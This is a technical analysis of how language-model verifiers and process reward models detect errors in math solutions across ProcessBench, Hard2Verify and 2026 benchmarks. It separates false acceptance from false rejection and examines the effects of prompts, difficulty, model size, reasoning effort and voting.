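Skywork-PRM-7B rejected 95.89% of the flawed solutions but located the first error in only 5.48%. Its false acceptance rate is 4.1%, not the 94.5% that results from counting every failure to locate the first error as a false acceptance. The model is still poor at distinguishing flawed solutions from sound ones, because it rejects almost everything, including 14 of the 17 sound solutions.

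Its verdicts on single steps are worse than chance. It accepted 51.6% of the sound steps and 74.5% of the wrong ones, so reversing every verdict would raise its balanced accuracy from 38.5% to 61.5%. It would get results like these if it tended to reject early steps, which are mostly sound, and accept later ones, which are more often wrong.

Claude Sonnet 4 and UniversalPRM-7B located almost the same share of first errors but failed in different ways. Claude accepted 41% of the flawed solutions, while the PRM accepted 18% and usually flagged the wrong step. Claude's failures are worse for someone who only wants to filter out bad proofs.

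When a solution was flawed, GPT-5 was about four times as likely to blame the wrong step as to accept the solution. Some of this misplaced blame may come from the labelling rules. When a proof omits a case, a verifier might reasonably mark the step where the proof divides into cases, but the label may be on the conclusion, and the prompt has no rule for choosing between them.

### Two ways to ask for the first error

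Pandit and colleagues compared two prompts for finding the first error. With the direct prompt, as in ProcessBench, the model gives the number of the first wrong step. With the step-by-step prompt, it gives a verdict on every step, and the first step it rejects becomes the answer. Switching from the direct prompt to the step-by-step one raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's balanced F1 from 52.46 to 62.78 but lowered Seed-OSS-36B's from 45.18 to 33.55.

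The next table shows the two rates behind these scores separately. The share of errors located with the step-by-step prompt is derived as before.

| Critic model | Errors located, direct | Errors located, step by step | Sound solutions accepted, direct | Sound solutions accepted, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62.7% | 67.7% | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 51.3% | 52.4% | 81.0% |
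| gpt-oss-20B | 39.9% | 42.4% | 52.4% | 90.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.9% | 24.1% | 81.0% | 97.6% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 30.4% | 20.3% | 88.1% | 97.6% |

When Gemini labelled every step, its score rose entirely because it made fewer false rejections. It accepted 34 of the 42 sound solutions instead of 22, but located 81 first errors instead of 83. The researchers suggest that labelling every step makes a model inspect each one more closely and so become better at finding errors. That may be true of GPT-5, but it doesn't explain Gemini's gain.

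With the step-by-step prompt, 19 of the 23 critic models accepted more sound solutions and three accepted fewer. The share of errors located rose for ten models and fell for 13. One possible reason is that asking for the first incorrect step implies that there is one, even though the prompt allows the answer −1. Becoming more lenient made Seed-OSS-36B worse overall, because it already accepted most sound solutions and now found a third fewer errors.

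Pandit and colleagues advise testing both prompts on each verifier. Their results show that a first-error score depends partly on how the prompt is worded, so two studies of the same model can report different scores for that reason alone.

### Results from 2026

Zhou and colleagues also used Hard2Verify to test their method for adjusting a verifier's strictness. Their results are for the first-error task.

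| Verifier | First error located | Sound solutions accepted | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ProcessBench prompt | 12.8% | 94.0% | 22.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, stricter prompt | 18.0% | 78.6% | 29.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, stricter prompt and steering | 21.5% | 76.2% | 33.4 |
| gpt-oss-20B, low effort | 19.0% | 90.5% | 31.4 |
| FARE-20B | 28.5% | 76.2% | 41.5 |
| FARE-20B with steering | 37.3% | 81.0% | 51.1 |

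On the MATH subset of ProcessBench, a stricter prompt helped Qwen3-8B both locate errors and accept sound solutions. On Hard2Verify, a prompt adapted from Pandit and colleagues raised the share of errors it located by five points but lowered the share of sound solutions it accepted by 15, even with extended reasoning turned on. Steering did more for FARE-20B, a version of gpt-oss-20B trained to evaluate answers, and improved both rates. None of these small models performs nearly as well as GPT-5.

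Repeat tests of Qwen2.5-72B again gave different results. The model located 10.1% of first errors in both studies, but it accepted 42.9% of the sound solutions in Pandit and colleagues' study and 69.0% in Zhou and colleagues' study.

The newest step-level result comes from *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, in which GPT-5.4 mini checked every solution eight times with the original step-by-step prompt. A step counted as wrong if any run rejected it. Together, the runs caught about 90% of the wrong steps, so the false acceptance rate was about 10%, half that of GPT-5 in a single run. But extra runs can only add rejections, so false rejections rise too. The paper reports these as wrongly flagged steps per proof, not as a rate. Its own method, which rewrites a proof as self-contained parts and checks each separately, caught a similar share of wrong steps and wrongly flagged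 28% fewer sound ones.

Published Hard2Verify scores for the larger models of 2026 cover only whole solutions, with no step-level or first-error rates. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues report balanced accuracies between 81.0% and 86.0% for four of these models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

In *FaithSieve*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, a newer model than GPT-5, judge a different set of 350 olympiad proofs in algebra and number theory. For 72.3% of them, it correctly identified the first wrong step or recognised that the proof was sound. By the same measure, GPT-5's results on Hard2Verify work out at 66.0% with the direct prompt and 71.5% with the step-by-step one. The two sets differ in their problems and probably in their share of flawed proofs, so the figures do not show whether the newer model is better. When Wang and colleagues broke the proofs into smaller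 claims and checked suspicious ones with Lean, the figure for GPT-5.4 rose to 81.4%.

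## Problem difficulty and the strength of the solver

Verifiers usually score worse on harder problems, but harder test sets also tend to contain longer solutions from stronger generators. The table shows the share of first errors that each of seven verifiers located on ProcessBench's four subsets, ordered from easiest to hardest. Zheng and colleagues ran these tests in December 2024.

| First errors located | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
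|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 88.9% | 83.5% | 80.2% | 74.8% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 81.6% | 78.1% | 61.4% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o | 70.0% | 54.4% | 45.8% | 45.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 62.8% | 46.3% | 38.7% | 36.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 72.5% | 43.3% | 31.0% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 53.1% | 48.0% | 35.7% | 29.8% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 33.8% | 21.7% | 8.2% | 9.6% |

The next table shows how many sound solutions the same verifiers accepted.

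| Sound solutions accepted | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 97.9% | 95.1% | 95.6% | 91.7% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 95.3% | 79.3% | 54.6% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4o | 91.2% | 76.6% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 96.9% | 93.1% | 92.6% | 90.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.9% | 94.6% | 94.1% | 90.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 95.3% | 90.1% | 87.3% | 86.3% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 99.0% | 72.2% | 43.1% | 45.2% |

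All seven verifiers located fewer errors on Omni-MATH than on the easier GSM8K, and some also rejected far more sound solutions. GPT-4o's false rejection rate rose from 8.8% on GSM8K to 34.4% on Omni-MATH, and that of RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B, an open PRM trained in roughly the same way as Math-Shepherd, rose from 1.0% to 54.8%. Qwen2.5-72B, however, accepted more than 90% of sound solutions on every subset.

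### What else changes with difficulty

Solution length explains part of the rise in false rejections. Sound solutions average 5.1 steps in GSM8K and 8.7 in OlympiadBench, and each extra step is another chance for the model to reject the solution. If GPT-4o had rejected each OlympiadBench step independently and at its GSM8K rate, it would have accepted about 85% of the sound solutions, but it accepted only 58.4%. The same calculation for Qwen2.5-72B gives about 95%, close to the actual 92.6%.

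Longer solutions also make the first error harder to locate because there are more steps to choose from, so a lower score on flawed solutions doesn't necessarily mean more false acceptances. On OlympiadBench, RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B failed to locate the error in 91.8% of flawed solutions but accepted only 43.1% of sound ones. If it accepted flawed solutions no more often than sound ones, it rejected at least 48.7% of the flawed solutions at the wrong step. On GSM8K, where it accepted almost every sound solution, false acceptances could account for almost all of its 66.2% failure rate on flawed ones. Its false acceptance rate may therefore have been lower on OlympiadBench, although the problems there are harder.

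The labels are also less certain on hard problems. Based on the published agreement figures, an average annotator agreed with the final label on about 90% of flawed solutions and 99% of sound ones in GSM8K, compared with about 83% and 94% in Omni-MATH. This much disagreement could explain most of the six-point fall in the share of sound solutions that o1-mini and Qwen2.5-72B accepted, but not GPT-4o's fall of almost 26 points.

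Finally, the models that generated the solutions differ between subsets. Zheng and colleagues left four less accurate models out of the two hardest subsets, and those four had written 46% of the flawed GSM8K solutions. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, two of the largest generators, wrote 4% of the flawed solutions in GSM8K and 25% in Omni-MATH. The dataset lists the generator of each solution, but the paper does not report the verifiers' scores by generator.

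### Right answers with flawed working

On harder problems, a right answer is also weaker evidence that the working is sound.

| | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions with right answers | 200 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Of these, flawed | 7 (3.5%) | 94 (18.8%) | 161 (32.2%) | 259 (51.8%) |
| All flawed solutions | 207 | 594 | 661 | 759 |
| Of these, with right answers | 3.4% | 15.8% | 24.4% | 34.1% |

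A verifier can often tell that a solution is flawed without following the working, by solving the problem itself and comparing answers. If the verifier's own answer is right, a mismatch means that the solution contains a mistake. But this method can't detect flawed working that leads to the right answer.

Even a verifier that solved every problem correctly would accept some flawed solutions if it only compared answers. On ProcessBench, its false acceptance rate would be 3.4% for GSM8K problems and 34.1% for Omni-MATH problems. Its false rejection rate would be zero, because every sound solution in the benchmark has the right answer. It could not locate the errors in the solutions it rejected.

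Zheng and colleagues found that each generator's solutions with right answers were more often flawed on harder problems, and that no generator was notably worse than the others, so the change of generators does not explain the rising flaw rate. The true rates could be higher than the published ones because the solutions the researchers dropped were probably flawed more often than those they kept. Newer generators may have different rates.

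### The drop from ProcessBench to Hard2Verify

The same models score much lower on Hard2Verify's olympiad problems. Pandit and colleagues report that balanced F1 for finding the first error falls from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3 on Hard2Verify for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, and from 58.0 to 2.5 for Llama-3.3-70B.

Llama did worse on Hard2Verify than on Omni-MATH entirely because it located fewer first errors in flawed solutions. It located 28.2% of first errors on Omni-MATH but only two of 158 (1.3%) on Hard2Verify. It accepted 90.5% of sound solutions on Omni-MATH and 41 of 42 (97.6%) on Hard2Verify.

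Small differences in testing explain little of the gap between Llama's scores on ProcessBench and Hard2Verify. Its ProcessBench score comes from majority votes over eight attempts, but single runs still average 55.1. Its Hard2Verify score rises only to 7.3 when it labels every step instead of naming the first error directly.

Several larger differences could explain the rest. Hard2Verify has harder problems, stronger generators and stricter labels than ProcessBench. It also has far more open-ended problems (78.5%, compared with 10.3%), so a verifier can rarely rely on comparing answers. We cannot tell from the two scores alone how much each difference contributed.

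### Separating the problem from the generator

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested difficulty and generator strength separately. They used GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, each as both generator and verifier. Every model attempted 2,347 mathematics problems 64 times each, and the researchers measured a problem's difficulty by the average success rate on it. The verifiers then judged a sample of whole solutions, so placing an error at the wrong step does not affect the results.

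The researchers divided the problems into four groups by difficulty. The verifiers rejected more of the sound solutions as the problems got harder, but the share of flawed solutions they accepted showed no clear trend.

One reason verifiers reject correct solutions is that they often solve the problem themselves and get it wrong. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball from his six back to hers. Two of his six balls match in colour, and the bags end up with the same contents if he picks either one, so the probability is 1/3. GPT-4o counted only one of those two balls, which should have given 1/6, but it got 1/5 and rejected a solution that correctly gave 1/3. GPT-4.1 mini read GPT-4o's explanations for its false rejections in the hard group and judged that 39.1% contained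 a solving mistake.

But the study grades solutions only by their final answers, so a solution with a right answer and flawed working counts as sound. If a verifier notices the flaw and rejects the solution, the study records a false rejection. ProcessBench suggests that such solutions become much more common as problems get harder, so false rejections would appear to rise even if verifiers judged equally well. This grading can't entirely explain the rise, since GPT-4o also rejects more sound work on ProcessBench's harder subsets, where experts checked the working.

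Generator strength mainly affected the false acceptance rate. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the flawed solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those by Qwen3-32B. To keep difficulty from distorting this comparison, Zhou, Xu and colleagues used only problems on which every generator had given at least one wrong answer, and sampled one flawed solution per problem from each generator. Acceptance of sound solutions rose only slightly as generators got stronger.

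Weak generators make mistakes that are easier to spot. When asked for the probability that two random picks from the first six primes have an even sum, Llama-3.1-8B wrote that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but then counted that case as even and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B rejected the solution. GPT-4.1 mini checked the flawed solutions for contradictions like this, basic mathematical errors and missing final answers, and found fewer of them in solutions from stronger generators. A strong generator is more likely to overlook a case early and then reason consistently from there.

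Both patterns held with three prompts and with Qwen3-235B, a much larger verifier. But when Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B reasoned at length before giving a verdict, they accepted more flawed solutions on harder problems and also rejected more sound ones.

The cleanest way to test the effect of problem difficulty is to hold the solution generator fixed. *Variation in Verification* (ICLR 2026) does this for a weak, a medium and a strong generator, with GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B as verifiers. In every pairing of verifier and generator, the verifier accepted more of the correct solutions as the problems became easier. No newer study seems to have repeated this test with expert labels on the reasoning, which would avoid counting a solution as correct when flawed reasoning led to the right answer.

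### When solving ability helps

A model that is better at solving problems is usually better at checking them, but how much better depends on how difficult the problems are. Zhou, Xu and colleagues compared each verifier's success rate as a solver with its balanced accuracy. On problems of medium difficulty, which models solved 40% to 50% of the time on average, the two rose together almost linearly.

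On hard problems, greater solving ability improved verification little. Where the average success rate was 20% to 30%, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of the problems and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy of about 70%. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything but differed by about ten points as verifiers. Evidently, a model that could solve a problem could still miss errors in another solution to it.

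Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each check its own solutions to Hard2Verify problems. On most problems, the models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. The researchers take this as a sign that verifying is easier than solving.

A verifier that accepts every step is right on exactly the share of steps that are sound. To exceed that share, a verifier only has to reject more wrong steps than sound ones. Claude does this over the whole benchmark, even though it accepts 56% of the wrong steps.

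### Checking one's own work

Hard2Verify also lets us compare generators, since the same three models attempted the same 80 problems. All three verifiers caught Claude's errors most easily, which fits the finding that weaker generators make more obvious mistakes. As verifiers, GPT-5 and Gemini had the most trouble with Gemini's errors. GPT-5 wrote more fully sound solutions than Gemini, so the strongest generator did not produce the errors hardest to catch.

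The comparison does not control for difficulty, because the models failed on different problems. Four of Claude's 72 solutions were fully sound, compared with 38 of 128 from GPT-5 and Gemini combined. Claude's flawed solutions must therefore include some on easier problems that GPT-5 or Gemini solved.

Gemini rejected 7.1% of its own correct steps but 14.9% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 also rejected its own correct steps less often than those of other models, though its rates varied less between generators. Claude accepted nearly all correct steps, whichever model had written them.

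Gemini also missed a larger share of the errors in its own solutions than in any other model's. Pandit and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that language models have difficulty correcting their own errors. Gemini's errors may instead have been harder to spot, since GPT-5 also missed the largest share in Gemini's solutions. Claude caught a larger share of its own errors than of the stronger models' errors.

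*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) gives a reason to measure false acceptance on the generator whose work the verifier will check. It treats the false acceptance rate as varying from one error to the next rather than fixed for each verifier. Suppose a verifier accepts half of a generator's flawed solutions. If each check independently has a 50% chance of accepting any flawed solution, only 0.4% will pass eight checks. If the verifier instead always accepts the same half and always rejects the rest, 50% will pass any number of checks. A test on a different generator's mistakes, or on inserted ones, could miss the errors that the verifier always accepts.

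### Evidence from 2026

*AdvancedMathBench* tests newer verifiers on 888 proofs in university mathematics and gives separate results for 91 proofs of doctoral-level problems. In the table, a rejection counts only if the verifier gave an acceptable reason, so subtracting either of the last two columns from 100% gives an upper bound on false acceptance.

| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted, all | Valid proofs accepted, doctoral | Invalid proofs rejected for a good reason, all | Invalid proofs rejected for a good reason, doctoral |
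|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 53.3% | 55.1% | 63.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 68.5% | 55.8% | 63.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.3% | 81.5% | 51.5% | 58.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.8% | 96.5% | 35.0% | 47.2% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 95.3% | 95.9% | 32.0% | 32.5% |

GPT-5.5 rejected 21.1% of the valid proofs overall but 46.7% of those at doctoral level. Claude Opus 4.8 and gpt-oss-120B, which accepted nearly all valid proofs, did not become stricter at that level. Similarly, on ProcessBench, difficulty raised false rejection sharply for some verifiers and barely for others.

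Ten of the 11 verifiers tested did better at rejecting invalid proofs on the doctoral problems than overall. That doesn't mean harder mathematics makes errors easier to find, because the doctoral subset is small and the two sets may differ in their mix of proof generators. The researchers also chose proofs on which another verifier's repeated verdicts disagreed, so both sets lack obvious cases.

On the doctoral problems, better solvers rejected more invalid proofs. The rank correlation between the two abilities was 0.784, where 1 would mean the models ranked in the same order on both. But better solvers also tended to accept fewer valid proofs, with a correlation of −0.492. As a result, solving ability was only weakly related to balanced F1, with a correlation of 0.214.

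Research papers seem even harder to check. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, eight combined runs of GPT-5.4 mini caught about 60% of 109 known errors in 100 mathematics papers, compared with about 90% of the wrong steps in Hard2Verify. Difficulty isn't the only difference here either, since people wrote the papers and had missed each error until after they posted the first version.

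The same study tested GPT-5.5 on 16 AI-written proofs for research problems. In a single run with a direct prompt, the model found 54% of the 24 errors that expert referees had identified. Errors in research mathematics are therefore hard to catch even when a model wrote the proof, though 24 errors are too few to give a precise rate.

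## Model size, training and reasoning effort

A larger model usually verifies better than a smaller one from the same family, but families differ in which type of error becomes less common. The table shows results on ProcessBench's MATH subset for general models that Zheng and colleagues prompted as critics. Each verdict is the majority of eight attempts, and sizes are in billions of parameters (B).

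| Family | Size | First error located | Sound solutions accepted | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 7B | 30.8% | 45.1% | 54.9% |
| | 14B | 38.4% | 87.4% | 12.6% |
| | 32B | 36.7% | 95.8% | 4.2% |
| | 72B | 46.3% | 93.1% | 6.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 7B | 3.4% | 98.3% | 1.7% |
| | 14B | 25.4% | 92.4% | 7.6% |
| | 32B | 44.9% | 90.6% | 9.4% |
| Llama-3 | 8B | 28.6% | 9.1% | 90.9% |
| | 70B | 13.0% | 93.3% | 6.7% |

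Between 7B and 32B, the false rejection rate of the general Qwen2.5 models fell from 54.9% to 4.2%, but the share of first errors they located rose by only six points. That share improved clearly only at 72B. By contrast, the smallest of the Coder models, a version of Qwen2.5 specialised for programming, accepted almost everything. The larger Coder models located far more errors but rejected slightly more sound solutions.

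Greater size may have raised the false acceptance rate among the general Qwen2.5 models. The 7B model accepted only 45.1% of sound solutions, and presumably at most the same share of flawed ones. The 32B model failed to locate the error in 63.3% of flawed solutions. It accepted nearly all sound solutions, so most of those failures could be false acceptances.

Llama-3-70B located fewer than half as many first errors as Llama-3-8B. The smaller model rejected nearly every solution, and most of the errors in this subset fall in the first four steps, so a verifier that always flags an early step will sometimes pick the right one by chance. Because baseline behavior differs this much between models, a single size threshold for critique, such as the 13 billion parameters proposed with CriticBench, is unlikely to hold across model families.

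### Where size stops helping

On Hard2Verify's olympiad solutions, Pandit and colleagues also tested several sizes from each of three families. These are the rates for single steps.

| Family | Size | False rejection | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 7B | 15.6% | 86.8% |
| | 14B | 11.7% | 67.4% |
| | 72B | 3.2% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3 | 8B | 7.0% | 62.4% |
| | 14B | 5.8% | 63.2% |
| | 32B | 8.1% | 64.0% |
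| gpt-oss | 20B | 6.9% | 42.7% |
| | 120B | 5.5% | 38.3% |

The three Qwen3 models caught 293, 287 and 281 of the 780 wrong steps, so quadrupling the size did not help them catch more. Qwen2.5-72B caught fewer than half as many wrong steps as the 14B model, though it also rejected far fewer sound ones. Of the largest models in each family, only gpt-oss-120B made fewer errors of both kinds than the next size down, and that sixfold increase in size cut false acceptance by just four points.

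Larger Qwen3 models did better on ProcessBench, but most of the improvement came below 8B. On the Omni-MATH subset, Zhou and colleagues found that the 1.7B model located 8.0% of first errors, the 8B model 53.8% and the 14B model 59.6%. Hard2Verify's comparison starts at 8B, where the gains from size had already begun to shrink.

Other differences between models can outweigh their size. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of one), caught 45.8% of the wrong steps in Hard2Verify, while Qwen3-32B, which uses all of its parameters, caught 36.0%. The largest Qwen3 model, with 235 billion parameters, caught 47.7%, which is 1.9 points more than Qwen3-30B-A3B.

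The evidence for PRMs is just as mixed. On PRMBench, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B caught more wrong steps than the 7B version (38.7% against 30.6%) but also rejected more correct ones (6.2% against 4.6%). On Hard2Verify, the 72B version caught fewer wrong steps than the 7B version (22.1% against 28.0%), though these figures cover only half of the solutions and each PRM had its own cut-off. ReasonEval's larger version caught 48.4% of PRMBench's wrong steps, against 21.2% for the 7B version, but it also rejected 20.9% of correct steps, against 4.5%. Raising the cut-off on a single model could have much the same effect.

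### Longer reasoning

Some models let the user choose how much they reason before answering. Pandit and colleagues tested three of them at low, medium and high effort on Hard2Verify. From low to high effort, the balanced F1 for single steps rose from 61.46 to 74.64 for gpt-oss-120B and from 59.69 to 70.93 for gpt-oss-20B. GPT-5 improved by 12.3% in relative terms, which puts its low-effort score at about 76.

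These are combined scores, but the range of possible error rates is narrow. Every critic model in the main test accepted between 84% and 98% of correct steps. If gpt-oss-120B's acceptance rate at low effort was also in that range, its score of 61.46 means that it caught between 45% and 48% of wrong steps. At high effort it caught 61.7%. On that assumption, its false acceptance rate fell from between 52% and 55% to 38%, and changes in false rejection can explain little of the gain.

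In the first-error task, the effect of reasoning effort on the acceptance of sound solutions is less clear. In Pandit and colleagues' test at high effort, gpt-oss-20B located about twice as many first errors as in Zhou and colleagues' test at low effort, but it accepted only 52.4% of sound solutions instead of 90.5%. Longer reasoning may have made the model report errors in sound solutions, but the studies may also have used different prompts. With the step-by-step prompt, the model also accepted 90.5% at high effort, so more effort doesn't necessarily make it reject more sound solutions.

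### Repeated votes

Pandit and colleagues tested whether running a verifier several times and taking a vote could replace longer reasoning. For each solution, they collected 32 low-effort responses from gpt-oss-20B, drew between 4 and 16 at random, and took the majority label for each step. Balanced F1 hardly changed and stayed well below the score of one high-effort response.

On ProcessBench, however, QwQ-32B-Preview performs much better with voting. The table compares Zheng and colleagues' results on the MATH subset for one attempt and for eight votes.

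| Verifier | Located, one attempt | Located, eight votes | Sound accepted, one attempt | Sound accepted, eight votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 58.6% | 78.1% | 54.2% | 79.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 45.3% | 46.3% | 91.9% | 93.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37.7% | 35.4% | 53.9% | 75.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.7% | 30.8% | 63.8% | 45.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.2% | 3.4% | 25.6% | 98.3% |

QwQ's balanced F1 rose from 56.3 with a single attempt to 78.7 with a vote over eight, but the decoding method also changed. The single attempts used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. The eight votes used random sampling, because greedy decoding would have produced the same answer eight times. Without a score for one sampled attempt, we can't tell how much of the gain came from voting.

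With greedy decoding, a model that reasons at length can get stuck in a loop and never reach a verdict. A missing verdict would count as an error whether the solution is sound or flawed, which fits QwQ's improvement of 20 to 25 points on both kinds. A change in strictness alone would normally improve results on one kind and worsen them on the other.

The results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B show how much missing verdicts could matter. In its single attempts it accepted only a quarter of the sound solutions, probably because most of its answers contained no readable verdict. If it had actually rejected the other three quarters, it would presumably have rejected most flawed solutions too and located some first errors by luck, but it located only one of 594. The vote probably ignored the answers without a readable verdict and counted the rest, nearly all of which were "no error".

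The tasks also differ in how votes combine. When a verifier labels each step yes or no, a majority vote makes the model's more likely label for that step even more likely. If the model has a 40% chance of rejecting a certain wrong step in any one run, the majority of nine independent runs will reject it only 27% of the time. At 60%, the majority will reject it 73% of the time. Gains on some steps can therefore cancel losses on others. The reasoning used for the larger model implies that gpt-oss-20B at low effort caught between 43% and 46% of the wrong steps, so there is no reason to expect the gains to outweigh the losses.

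In the first-error task, a verifier chooses among many answers, so its wrong answers can differ from run to run. Suppose a verifier accepts a correct six-step solution in 40% of runs and flags each of the six steps in 10%. A single run will reject the solution 60% of the time, but the most common verdict in eight runs will usually be "no error". Voting therefore makes a verifier less likely to reject a correct solution when its objections vary between runs. It can also make a verifier pass a flawed solution, if "no error" gets more votes than the step with the mistake.

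Zhou and colleagues' results on Hard2Verify fit this account and are a cleaner test of it, because their single runs of Qwen3-8B also used sampling. Eight votes cut the model's false rejection rate from 21.4% to 7.9%, while the share of first errors it located rose from 18.0% to 18.8%. Voting took almost eight times as much computation. For FARE-20B, the evaluator built on gpt-oss-20B, voting cut the false rejection rate from 23.8% to 12.7% and left error detection at 28%.

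Qwen2.5-7B was an exception, accepting fewer sound solutions with eight votes than with one attempt. The change in decoding may explain this too.

### Smaller models with better prompts

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared two frontier models (GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) with four smaller open models (gpt-oss at 20B and 120B, and Qwen3.5 at 35B and 122B). The models judged whole olympiad proofs from three sets that human experts had graded. A proof graded on the usual 0 to 7 scale counted as sound only if it had full marks, so accepting one that lost a point for a small slip was a false acceptance.

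The study ran three general prompts three times each and measured balanced accuracy and self-consistency, the share of proofs on which all three runs gave the same verdict. Averaged over prompts and datasets, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models were up to about 25 points less consistent.

Nearly all of the accuracy gap between the small and frontier models comes from false acceptance. The small models' average false acceptance rate was 13.3 points higher, while average false rejection rates differed by only 1.1 points. A strict step-by-step prompt brought false acceptance close to zero for most models but made them reject many sound proofs. It lowered the balanced accuracy of GPT-5.2 at high effort by 27.3 points, the largest drop of any model. Because the averages include this prompt, they may understate how well GPT-5.2 does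 with a suitable one. The prompt's inclusion may also explain why Gemini at low effort had the best average, even though more effort made every model more consistent.

Naik and colleagues then read some of the flawed proofs that the small models had accepted and found two common failures. Sometimes the verifier repeated the faulty argument and approved it, as when gpt-oss-120B passed an invalid combination of inequalities. At other times it found a gap, filled it with its own argument, and credited the proof for that argument.

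To find out whether the models could catch such errors, the researchers took 140 flawed and 60 sound proofs and had GPT-5 mini describe the error in each flawed one. They checked 15 of these descriptions by hand. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then searched for prompts that would get gpt-oss-120B to find the described errors. One of the resulting prompts makes use of the second failure by telling the model to try to repair the proof and to reject any proof that needs repairs.

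Using 12 prompts, gpt-oss-120B found 137 of the 140 errors, although the paper's introduction gives the number as 135. With only the strictest prompt, it found 108. With the same 12 prompts, gpt-oss-20B rejected 137 of the flawed proofs and Qwen3.5-35B rejected 90, and about 85% of those rejections identified the described error.

This shows that the model can find nearly every error when given the right prompt for each, but the 12 prompts together would make a poor verifier. One of them alone rejected 37.3% of sound proofs, so if a proof failed whenever any prompt rejected it, the false rejection rate would be at least that high.

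A second search therefore aimed at balanced accuracy. The resulting system also makes 12 calls, five with a general grading prompt and seven with specialised prompts, such as one that checks whether each theorem's conditions hold. It accepts a proof if at least eight calls accept it. On ProofBench, one of the three datasets, the system raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2% and its self-consistency from 76.8% to 92.0%, though Claude Code had tuned the prompts only on gpt-oss-120B.

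On IMO-GradingBench, which supplied the 200 tuning proofs, gpt-oss-120B with these prompts accepted 14% of the flawed proofs and rejected 14% of the correct ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro at low effort also accepted 14% of the flawed proofs, and GPT-5.2 at high effort accepted 5%. (The paper calls 14% "well below" 5%, which is evidently a mistake.) No model rejected a smaller share of the correct proofs than gpt-oss-120B with the 12 calls.

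Naik and colleagues conclude that frontier models aren't essential for checking proofs. Their balanced accuracy results support this, but the best small system still accepted almost three times as many flawed proofs as GPT-5.2, which matters to someone who mainly wants to keep flawed proofs out. The overlap with the tuning proofs may also make the small system look better than it is.

Repeating each model's best single prompt 12 times gave less accurate and less consistent results than varied prompts, even with the voting threshold that turned out best, so the improvement didn't come just from making 12 calls. Merging all the instructions into one long prompt did about as well as an ordinary prompt. Repeated runs tend to make the same mistakes, which also fits the weak effect of voting on Hard2Verify. High reasoning effort helped the small models too, but varied prompts without it did better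 than high effort alone, except in gpt-oss-120B's balanced accuracy.

### Training for both errors

Anyone training a verifier has to decide how heavily to penalize passing a wrong solution and rejecting a right one. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) sets a goal for OSVerify, an open-source checking system, of rejecting as many invalid solutions as possible while keeping false rejection below a small limit. It prioritizes catching invalid solutions because a system that builds on its own results accumulates any false lemmas the verifier passes. Balanced scores don't reflect this goal because they weight the two errors equally.

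Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained their verifiers by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns from a score for each. In their experiments, the score for a readable answer was

reward = 0.7 × step score + 0.3 × verdict score

The verdict score is 1 if the verifier judges the whole proof correctly and 0 otherwise. On a flawed proof, the step score is the share of sound steps accepted multiplied by the share of wrong steps caught, so accepting every step earns nothing. On a sound proof, the step score is 1 if the verifier accepts every step, but a single false rejection reduces it to 0 and loses the whole reward.

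A reward that punishes both errors did not guarantee a balanced verifier. With the same reward, the researchers trained a 4B model on PRM800K's human labels, and it accepted about 79% of the proofs in IMO-GradingBench, of which only 30% were sound. Its balanced accuracy was 57.0%, so it accepted sound proofs 14 points more often than flawed ones. If x is the false acceptance rate as a percentage, then

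0.30 × (x + 14) + 0.70 × x = 79

and x is about 75. The false rejection rate comes to about 11%. These derived rates assume that nearly all of the model's answers were readable. PRM800K's solutions are short and have final answers, which may be why the model learned so little about what a proof has to justify. The same model trained on proofs with Lean-based labels had a balanced accuracy of 66.4%.

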